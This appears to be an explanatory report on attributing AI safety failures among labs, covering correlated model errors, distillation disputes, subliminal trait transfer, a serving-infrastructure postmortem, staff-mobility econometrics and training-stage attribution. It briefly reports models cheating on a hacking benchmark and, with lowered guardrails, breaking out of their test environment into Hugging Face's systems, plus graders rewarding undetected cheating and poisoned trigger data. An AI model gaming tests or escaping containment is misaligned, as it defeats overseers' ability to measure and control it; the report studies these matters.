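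B's deviation from average = λ × A's deviation + B's own deviation.

If λ is 0.5 and A's deviation has the same variance as B's own, the two labs' failure rates correlate at 0.5/√(0.5² + 1) ≈ 0.45. A single accident at A may then have caused a weakness that appears at both labs, even though the weakness looks like two independent findings.

### Six labs that count as fewer than two

The formula for one model's correlated answers, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), also works for labs, and its result is called the effective sample size. If the outcomes of n labs all have variance σ² and correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is σ² divided by the effective sample size. Six labs whose outcomes correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 6/3.5 ≈ 1.7 independent labs. Adding more labs hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If failure rates vary between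 labs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the six has a standard error of 7.6 points, compared with 4.1 if the labs were independent.

The loss matters for general claims, such as that six labs tried a training method and none saw any harm. But correlation helps when comparing two labs. The variance of the difference between their failure rates is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it, because anything that raises both rates by the same amount cancels out. The effect of a shared input doesn't cancel out if one lab used more of it than the other.

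Correlations between leading models' errors can be higher than 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.771. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At the mean correlation for the models, three of them provide as much evidence as 3/2.54 ≈ 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation would arise between any competent forecasters, since a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Forecasting errors also aren't safety outcomes, so the figure can't simply be put into the formula for a safety comparison.

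### Web text and wrong answers in common

Models from different labs may fail alike because they were trained on overlapping web text. Outsiders rarely know what a leading lab trained on, so this is hard to test directly, but they can check whether models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right. They then used a regression to estimate which characteristics went with higher agreement.

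| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

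A shared developer raises agreement only slightly. On Helm, the regression predicts 62% agreement for two models of average accuracy from the same company, and 74% for two more accurate models from different companies. In a third test, where 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, the estimated effect of a shared developer was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The standard errors for the leaderboards are probably too small, because the 2,485 pairs come from only 71 models.

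The models may agree on wrong answers because they trained on the same misconceptions, or because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would also mislead people. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute too, since two models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong and counted as agreeing. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors, so it may partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

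In the Helm data, a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, and an analyst who counted the two companies separately would in effect count one model twice.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%. Comparing labs cannot explain these errors, because every lab has the same score on them.

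Shared data doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses, though, as Chang and colleagues' repeated training runs showed for jailbreaks.

### Training on another lab's outputs

Distillation links labs more directly than web text does. Published papers document it on a small scale. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* relays a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. It reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in several languages. American labs also train on output from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China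 Morning Post report that the US lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

The disputes of 2026 concern data collection on a far larger scale, which American labs say they never authorised. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. On 8 September, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, and MeriTalk lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targeted models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s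 GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays an October report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model.

Most of this evidence comes from competitors, who hold the account records. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to establish the October claims, and that similar outputs alone don't prove copying. Moonshot had earlier denied using distillation to develop its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs.

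American companies also disagree among themselves about distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a July letter from Nvidia, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which defended distillation as an essential technique and urged policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. Attribution doesn't depend on who is right about the law, because licensed copying links two labs' outcomes just as unlicensed copying does.

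According to Caixin Global, the US advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If this is true, some of the skill that K3 showed in attacking a simulated network in the government tests may derive from Anthropic's work, but K3's lack of refusals probably doesn't. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer when an unauthorised lab distils its models. It has an interest in this claim and published no measurements with it, but the mechanism is plausible. A student model learns from the answers its developer collects, and the campaigns mostly collected answers about coding, tool use and reasoning, where a model seldom has reason to refuse.

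*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) offers some independent support. It tested eight methods that make a model rely less on misleading patterns in its data, and found that ordinary distillation did not consistently pass the improvement on. Many student models relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. This behaviour is only loosely comparable to refusing harmful requests. Still, a single failure may result from both an ability that originated at one lab and another lab's decision not to train refusals.

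Anthropic also reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days, most of them to Claude Opus, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It also says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Anyone who tested either company's models through that company's service at the time may have been scoring Claude instead. A tester who downloads the weights and runs them privately avoids this problem.

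### Traits hidden in unrelated data

When a lab trains on another model's outputs, filtering them by content may not remove everything harmful, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes named the teacher's animal as its favourite, although none of those answers mentioned the animal. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

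Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, as Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, point out. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. If the student starts where the teacher did, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by approximately ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

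d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the step therefore never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee would not hold if the student started from different weights, because its outputs would respond differently.

Two leading labs that each pretrain their own models don't meet this condition, but smaller developers often do because many start from another lab's base model. If two developers start from the same open model and one trains on the other's outputs, a trait could pass between their models without any visible trace in the data.

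It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small addition to the weights, and only for some sizes of that addition. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one from training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results may not explain what happened with its models. Other researchers have since passed biases between different model families using more open-ended text, so using a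 different base model doesn't guarantee safety either.

### Contractors, benchmarks and published methods

Labs buy human ratings, worked examples and training tasks from outside companies, and one contractor may serve several labs. Scale AI, for example, worked for Google, OpenAI and Meta before Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. If a contractor's instructions lead its raters to prefer confident answers to careful ones, all its clients' models may become overconfident, and comparing those clients will show no difference. There is little public evidence on how much this matters, partly because outsiders can rarely find out which labs share a contractor.

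A lab can also use a rival's model to write and grade training material. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and solutions, judge the outputs of Z.ai's models, and score and filter training data, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the grader tends to overlook a certain kind of cheating, a lab that trains on its grades may reward that cheating, even if the lab never copies the grader's own answers.

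Benchmarks can also influence several labs at once. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Z.ai all use ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill from the University of California, Berkeley. Models had tried to cheat on it before, and its designers had built in a way to detect cheating. A flaw that let cheating go undetected would raise scores at every company that used the test. If the companies chose their training methods by those scores, the flaw would also affect how their models behave.

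A shared benchmark can't by itself explain a failure that occurred at only one of its users, so the explanation has to include what that user did differently. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ExploitGym's answers, but the other three companies used the same test. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' guardrails for its evaluation, and the models found a vulnerability in the environment that was supposed to contain them.

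Labs that adopt a published method also adopt its side effects, and staff who change employers bring unpublished methods with them. For example, Lu and colleagues saw a loss of refusals after DPO on helpfulness data. If several labs used a similar step and none corrected for it, all their models would refuse less and none would stand out. The closest measurement across developers comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that agreement was 7.6 points higher between models with a shared architecture. The published design may not explain the whole increase, because models with the same architecture often descend from the same base model and so may also share weights and data.

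### Faults in chips, clouds and software

A model's behaviour can also get worse without any change to its training. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first failure sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18%, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%. Customers were using the same model, but their chance of a degraded answer depended heavily on which company's service they had bought.

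On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers with Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer containing Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault involved a bug in a supplier's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates for the next token, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem had been masking the bug. In late August 2025 the company removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause, and the bug began to affect answers. The compiler bug and two of Anthropic's decisions, to use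 the approximate method and to remove the workaround, were all necessary for the fault, so the Shapley value would assign each of the three a third of the blame.

The postmortem describes poor answers, not harmful ones, and doesn't show that the compiler bug affected other companies. But a similar fault could change safety outcomes. Refusals often begin with one highly probable token, so an error that drops the most probable token could turn some refusals into compliance. A tester who saw the refusal rate fall might blame post-training, even though the weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Running the same prompts on the same model through two cloud services would help reveal such a fault, unless it affected both equally.

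### The lab still chooses its inputs

One can reply that a shared input is no excuse, because labs decide what to buy, copy and filter. This reply relies on comparing each lab's outcome with what it would have been without the input, with everything else unchanged. In the contaminated dataset example, Y(1) is 30% and Y(0) is 20%, so using the dataset raised Y by 10 percentage points at each lab. That holds even if all six labs used it and the variance between them is zero.

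Another counterfactual is to replace the lab with one of the other five. If all six use the dataset, the replacement's model also fails 30% of the time, so the lab's effect is zero. Both answers are correct. The 10-point effect is a reason to hold each lab responsible for its choice of data, and the zero effect means that switching to one of the other labs won't help a customer.

The reply is strongest where the lab had a workable alternative. If the best available filter would have removed 60% of the dataset's effect, a lab that skipped the filter could have avoided 6 of the 10 points. Avoiding the other 4 would have meant giving up the data. For a hidden trait of the kind that Cloud and colleagues found, a content filter might remove almost none of the effect, and the lab would have to change its source or its base model. Public web text is hard for any leading lab to replace. Anthropic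 could avoid the compiler bug by switching to an exact method with a small loss of efficiency, and it did so once it had found the problem. A lab that collects a rival's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts has the weakest excuse, because obtaining that input takes considerable effort.

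## Separating the effect of staff from the effect of the lab

Labs also hire one another's staff. If a lab owes its good safety record to a dozen people, its later systems may be less safe once they leave, and its reputation will then be misleading. Economists have the same problem with wages, since a well-paid worker may be unusually productive or may just work for a generous firm. They separate the two effects by following people who change jobs, which leading AI researchers do often.

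### How often researchers move

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks professional profiles, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. More recent figures come from Zeki Data, which followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results, which appear here below SignalFire's retention figures.

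| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |
| Destination of people who left DeepMind in the past year (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | – | 21% |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |

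Growth changes a lab's staff more than departures do. A lab that grows 152% a year has 2.52 times as many researchers as it had a year earlier, so 60% are new even if nobody has left. The same calculation gives 49% for OpenAI and 21% for DeepMind. A safety record from two years ago is therefore largely the record of a smaller and different group of people.

SignalFire's 64% figure for Meta covers the whole company, because it relies on what people write on LinkedIn, where Meta's AI division has no separate entry. SignalFire's ratios also don't show how many people moved. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, doesn't list OpenAI among Anthropic's six most common sources of recruits, so the flow between the two companies may be lopsided but small. SignalFire (2026) gives no flows between labs.

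Zeki excludes managers and executives, who make many of the decisions that affect safety. Its method would miss the July 2026 departure of one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives, which Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*. Neither company's figures separate safety staff from other researchers.

### Why only movers identify the split

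Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis proposed the standard method in 1999, for wages:

outcome = person effect + firm effect + error.

In an invented example of how it would work for AI, four people each lead the safety training of two models, with one leader per model. The outcome is each model's failure rate.

| Lead | First model | Second model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lab A, 10% | Lab A, 10% | 0 |
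| Ben | Lab A, 14% | Lab B, 22% | +8 |
| Chloe | Lab B, 22% | Lab A, 18% | −4 |
| Dan | Lab B, 22% | Lab B, 22% | 0 |

Lab A's models fail 13% of the time on average and lab B's 22%, a gap of 9 points. An analyst can't use Ana's and Dan's records to explain this gap, because Ana worked only at lab A and Dan only at lab B. Dan's models fail 12 points more often than Ana's, but the reason could be Dan, lab B or any mixture of the two. If the analyst adds 5 points to lab B's effect and subtracts 5 from Dan's, the equation fits their records exactly as well.

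Ben and Chloe worked at both labs, so comparing each person's results at the two labs cancels out their person effects. Lab B adds an estimated 8 points to Ben's failure rate and 4 to Chloe's, an average of 6. The lab therefore accounts for 6 of the 9 points, and the other 3 arise because the people who led lab B's models would have had higher failure rates at either lab.

If a third lab, C, had never exchanged staff with A or B, an analyst could not place it on the same scale, because its results might reflect excellent staff and poor methods, or the reverse. If people had moved between B and C, the analyst could compare A with C through B, even if nobody had moved between A and C.

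### Too few movers

With few movers, chance makes labs look more different than they are. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in one model's failure rate, and M the number of people who have led one model at each of two labs. On average,

(estimated gap)² = (true gap)² + 2σ²/M.

If σ is 4 points and there are two movers, the last term is 16, so two identical labs will typically appear to be 4 points apart. With 50 movers, the apparent gap falls to 0.8 points. Economists call this limited-mobility bias. It arises when an analyst uses the spread of the estimated firm effects to measure how much firms matter, because squaring turns errors in both directions into extra variance. *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches* (2024) explains that the individual estimates are not biased and are as likely to be too high as too low.

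*Leave-out estimation of variance components* (Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten, 2018) removes the bias by estimating each observation's error from a fit that leaves that observation out. In the example, leaving out Chloe's record gives a gap of 8, and leaving out Ben's gives 4. The errors in these two estimates are independent, so the product of the estimates, 32, equals the square of the true gap on average. Squaring the combined estimate of 6 gives 36, which is too high on average. The method needs the labs to stay connected when any one mover is left out, so it can't work with a single mover.

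The correction can be large. When Kline and colleagues applied it to wages in the Italian region of Veneto, the estimated share of wage variance due to firms fell from 20% to 13%. They also found a correlation of 0.28 between person and firm effects, where an older correction had shown very little correlation. Well-paid workers tended to gather at well-paying firms, but noise had hidden this pattern because an error that overstates a firm's effect on pay also understates the effects of its workers. With AI labs, the uncorrected method would likewise exaggerate the importance of the lab and could hide a tendency for careful people to gather at careful labs.

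It also matters which labs the movers have worked at. If many people had moved among American labs and many among Chinese labs, but only three had moved between the two groups, any comparison across the groups would depend on those three. Kline and colleagues call such a weak connection a bottleneck, and their confidence intervals allow for it.

### What fails when the outcome is a model

A wage belongs to one worker, but hundreds of people can contribute to a leading model. The equation then becomes

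failure rate = lab effect + Σ (weight × person effect) + error,

where the sum runs over everyone who worked on the model and the weights reflect how much each person mattered. Outsiders don't know the weights. Even a list of names helps little. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left the company, according to Nolan. With 29 person effects and one system, countless combinations fit the result equally well.

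If 300 people contributed equally to a model, replacing one of them with someone 30 points better would lower its failure rate by 0.1 points. Chang and colleagues found that a single small model typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. A lead may well have far more than 1/300 of the influence, but to estimate that effect the analyst has to know who led what.

Colleagues also move between labs together. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed soon after. If the three keep working on the same projects, an analyst can estimate only their joint effect. That estimate may be enough for an employer hiring a whole team, but the analyst can't use it to predict what would happen if one of the three left.

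The equation also gives each person the same effect at every lab, which is doubtful for safety staff because a lead who can delay a release at one lab may only be able to advise at another. Lab effects also change when people bring methods with them. Once colleagues have learned a method, they keep using it after its inventor leaves, so the inventor's effect becomes part of the lab's effect. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, so some of what now looks like Anthropic's effect may have begun as the effect of individuals at OpenAI.

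People also move for reasons connected with the outcome, which violates the method's central assumption. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists twelve people who left one of the two companies and publicly criticised its conduct. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, said safety had taken second place to products. Suppose a lab halves its testing time, its head of safety resigns in protest, and the next model fails 16% of the time instead of 10%. A comparison of the two models would attribute the 6-point increase to the resignation, even if the model would have failed just as often had the head of safety stayed.

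Moves for other reasons are more useful. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, said she was leaving because the role was affecting her health. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Her reason probably has little to do with how often either lab's models fail. Pay is a less clear-cut reason, because a lab that can outbid its rivals for staff can probably also afford more testing. Fortune (2026) notes that young labs struggle to match the largest companies' cash offers.

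Finally, there are few models. Suppose the error in one model's failure rate is 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap between two labs, an analyst would need about 45 people who had each led a different model at each lab. No two labs are likely to have exchanged that many leads.

### How researchers tested the idea in schools

Education researchers have much more data, and they have used staff moves to check whether a person's record predicts later results. A teacher's value-added is the teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, estimated by comparing those scores with what the pupils' earlier results and backgrounds would predict. These estimates could be too high for teachers who regularly get pupils who would have improved anyway.

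*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) tested this with more than 18 million test results from a large American school district. It estimated each teacher's value-added from other years' classes. When a teacher joined or left a grade, it compared the change in the average value-added of the grade's teachers with the change in average scores from one year's pupils to the next. For example, if a teacher leaves one of a grade's four equal-sized classes and the replacement's value-added is 0.2 standard deviations higher, the grade's average score should rise by 0.05 standard deviations.

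The researchers defined forecast bias as

B = 1 − λ,

where λ is the actual gain in scores for each point of predicted gain. Their estimate of B was 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%, so the ratings predicted the changes almost exactly. When they left pupils' earlier scores out of the ratings, the bias exceeded 40%.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced the main result in North Carolina and then repeated the comparison using pupils' scores from the year before they had these teachers. The teachers could not have affected those scores, so λ should have been zero, but it was 0.144 (standard error 0.021). Grades that gained highly rated teachers were also gaining better-prepared pupils. Rothstein attributed most of this to excluding some classrooms from the data, and put the forecast bias at about 15% after adjusting for it. Chetty and colleagues confirmed the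 correlation in their own data, but the two sides never agreed on what it meant.

Even a 15% bias would leave most of the predicted gain intact, although Rothstein warns that the ratings of teachers with unusual classes could be badly wrong. In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger also found that a teacher's value-added at one Los Angeles school predicted their impact at another without bias, even when the schools' average scores were very different.

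Both checks would carry over to AI. The equivalent of a pupil's earlier score is the base model's failure rate before the safety team starts work, and the 40% figure is some indication of how misleading a comparison without it could be. For Rothstein's check, an evaluator would look at the models a lab finished before a new safety lead arrived. If their failure rates were already falling, some of the later improvement probably isn't due to the new lead.

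### The missing study of safety staff

It is unclear whether anyone has linked the moves or departures of safety staff to how models later behave. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that safety-minded people tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures. It argues that any insights they produce there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models, but offers no measurements of those models to support this.

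The closest statistical work is on company value. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the network of AI staff moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. A company one standard deviation more central in this network was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after they accounted for workforce size and other characteristics. They also compared companies whose position improved sharply with others that had followed a similar path until then. That design could work for safety, but it would need different data, because they identified AI jobs by keywords across whole companies, and the ten most central American firms included Walmart and General Motors.

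To study the effect of safety staff, researchers would need to know who led each stage of each model's development, when, and whether they could delay a release. They would need results from the same tests on models from before and after each move, including models that the lab never released, and the failure rate when the safety team took over. Several runs of the same training recipe would show how much of any change was due to chance. The researchers would also need the reasons for each departure, preferably from both the employee and the lab, so that they could analyse departures over safety separately. Labs already hold most of this information, and a lab that assigned its own teams to models at random could avoid the problem of staff moving for reasons connected to safety.

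## Estimating what one stage of training contributed

Even when nobody can separate a team's contribution from its lab's, it may be possible to find out what the team's stage of training did to the model. The most direct method is to train the model again without that stage and compare the two models.

### Retraining without the stage

The amount of retraining needed to leave out a stage depends on when the stage took place. Leaving out the last stage takes no retraining, because the copy of the model that the lab saved just before it is already the model without it. Leaving out an earlier stage means repeating everything that came afterwards, and for a part of pretraining that can be most of the project. Removing training examples one at a time would take one retraining per example, which *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls infeasible for large language models.

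A single retrained model wouldn't settle the matter anyway, given the variation between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express this as a formula. If f is the outcome of training on a given dataset and f̂ is a prediction of it, the average squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

Better methods can shrink (f̂ − E[f])², but even complete knowledge of the data cannot remove Var(f), the part due to chance. In Chang and colleagues' small models, changing only the post-training seed typically moved a model's failure rate 2.1 points from the average. The difference between one model with a post-training stage and one without it would therefore have a standard error of about 2.1 × √2 ≈ 3 points. Estimating the stage's average effect to within 2 points would take about nine runs with the stage and nine without. A pretraining stage, where the typical deviation was 3.4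 points, would take about 23 of each.

An average can also miss part of the effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training data can change the spread of outcomes without changing their mean. Suppose every run fails 5% of the time without a certain stage, but with it, one run in twenty always fails and the rest never do. The stage doesn't change the average failure rate, but a lab would still want to know about its effect.

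### An estimate from the training record

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid retraining by calculating what the missing stage would have changed. Let S be the set of training steps in the stage, θ_K the model's final weights, and θ_K(0_S) the weights it would have had without those steps. Let γ measure some behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The effect of the stage, Y(1) − Y(0), is then

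τ_S = γ(θ_K) − γ(θ_K(0_S)).

Only γ(θ_K) is known. For ordinary gradient descent, the estimate of the difference works as follows:

1. For each step t in the stage, take the change it made to the weights, u_t = −η_t g_t. Here g_t is the gradient, the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
2. Carry this change forward. Each later step k would have gone differently from different weights. To a first approximation, it multiplies the change by a propagator matrix, M_k = I − η_k H_k, where the Hessian H_k describes how the gradient varies with the weights.
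3. Project the result on the gradient of the behaviour at the final weights: τ̂_t = ∇γ(θ_K)ᵀ M_{K−1} … M_{t+1} u_t.
4. Add up τ̂_t over all the steps in the stage.

The full method also handles momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. It therefore tracks a shift in the weights together with a shift in the velocity, the accumulated direction of movement. With momentum μ and weight decay λ, one later step gives

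new weight shift = (I − η_k(H_k + λI)) × weight shift − η_k μ × velocity shift,

new velocity shift = (H_k + λI) × weight shift + μ × velocity shift.

The steps before the projection do not depend on the behaviour being studied, so an analyst can do most of the work once and reuse the results for any number of test questions.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and the behaviour of interest is θ itself. The stage has two steps with the training error ½(θ − 1)², which pull θ towards 1. One later step, with the error ½θ², pulls it back towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance to its target, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and finally to 0.375. Without the stage, θ would have stayed at 0, so the stage's true effect is 0.375.

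The Hessian is 1 throughout, so each propagator is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The first step's change of 0.5 passes through two more steps and becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second step's change of 0.25 passes through one more step and becomes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The estimate is their sum, 0.25, which is a third too low.

Each 0.125 is the exact effect of removing one step. Adding them underestimates the effect of the whole stage, because when only one step is missing, the other makes up part of the loss. If the stage had ten steps instead of two, the true effect would be about 0.5 and the estimate about 0.005, since nine steps do nearly as well as ten. A long and thorough stage could therefore receive almost no credit or blame.

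Adding up the stage's changes before carrying them forward avoids this error and gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the estimation error, but only for this method, not for the sum of separate steps. In the example, the limit is zero, but the sum of separate steps is wrong by 0.125.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, each trained in three stages on different data. Handwritten digits, for example, were upright in the first stage, rotated by 45 degrees in the second and by 90 in the third. X-rays came from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. The researchers retrained each model leaving out one stage at a time, and correlated each stage's estimated effects with its actual effects across test examples.

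| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small network | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair in photographs (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these correlations are high, but a correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were a tenth of the true effect. The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for each stage, so these results don't show whether the method can identify which of two stages mattered more, which someone assigning blame needs to know.

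Surprisingly, the X-ray estimates matched the exact answer for stage 3 less well than they matched retraining for the earlier stages. Stage 3 is the last stage, so the model saved before it gives the exact answer without retraining. Some of the error must arise within the stage itself, possibly in part because the method adds up separate steps.

Another experiment checked whether the estimates get the direction of a stage's effect right. A model that learns to recognise blonde hair may also learn to recognise gender, because the two are correlated in the photographs. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to this. Retraining without the two stages with the highest estimates lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the stage with the lowest estimate raised it by 0.086. This supports using the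 method to choose which stages to investigate, though not necessarily to divide the blame among them.

The method works less well when harmful data is spread thinly. In one experiment, poisoned images taught a classifier to respond to a hidden trigger. Batches made up entirely of poisoned images stood out clearly, but when every batch contained a few, the scores no longer separated bad batches from good ones. Harmful text in a pretraining dataset is more likely to be scattered like this.

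### What changes in large models

Zhang and colleagues' formulas describe gradient descent with momentum, but developers train most large language models with AdamW, which also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the stage method, measured how much this mismatch reduces accuracy when estimating the effect of single training examples. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, estimates from formulas for plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.48 with retraining results, compared with 0.84 for AdamW formulas. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using the AdamW formulas raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The plain formulas also left out momentum, so the mismatch may reduce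 accuracy less for Zhang and colleagues' method.

The first-order approximation also gets worse as training gets longer. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the first-order effect exactly by working backwards from the final behaviour through every training step. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B with all random choices fixed and used MAGIC to predict the effect of removing a random 1% of the data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while older methods did no better than guessing.

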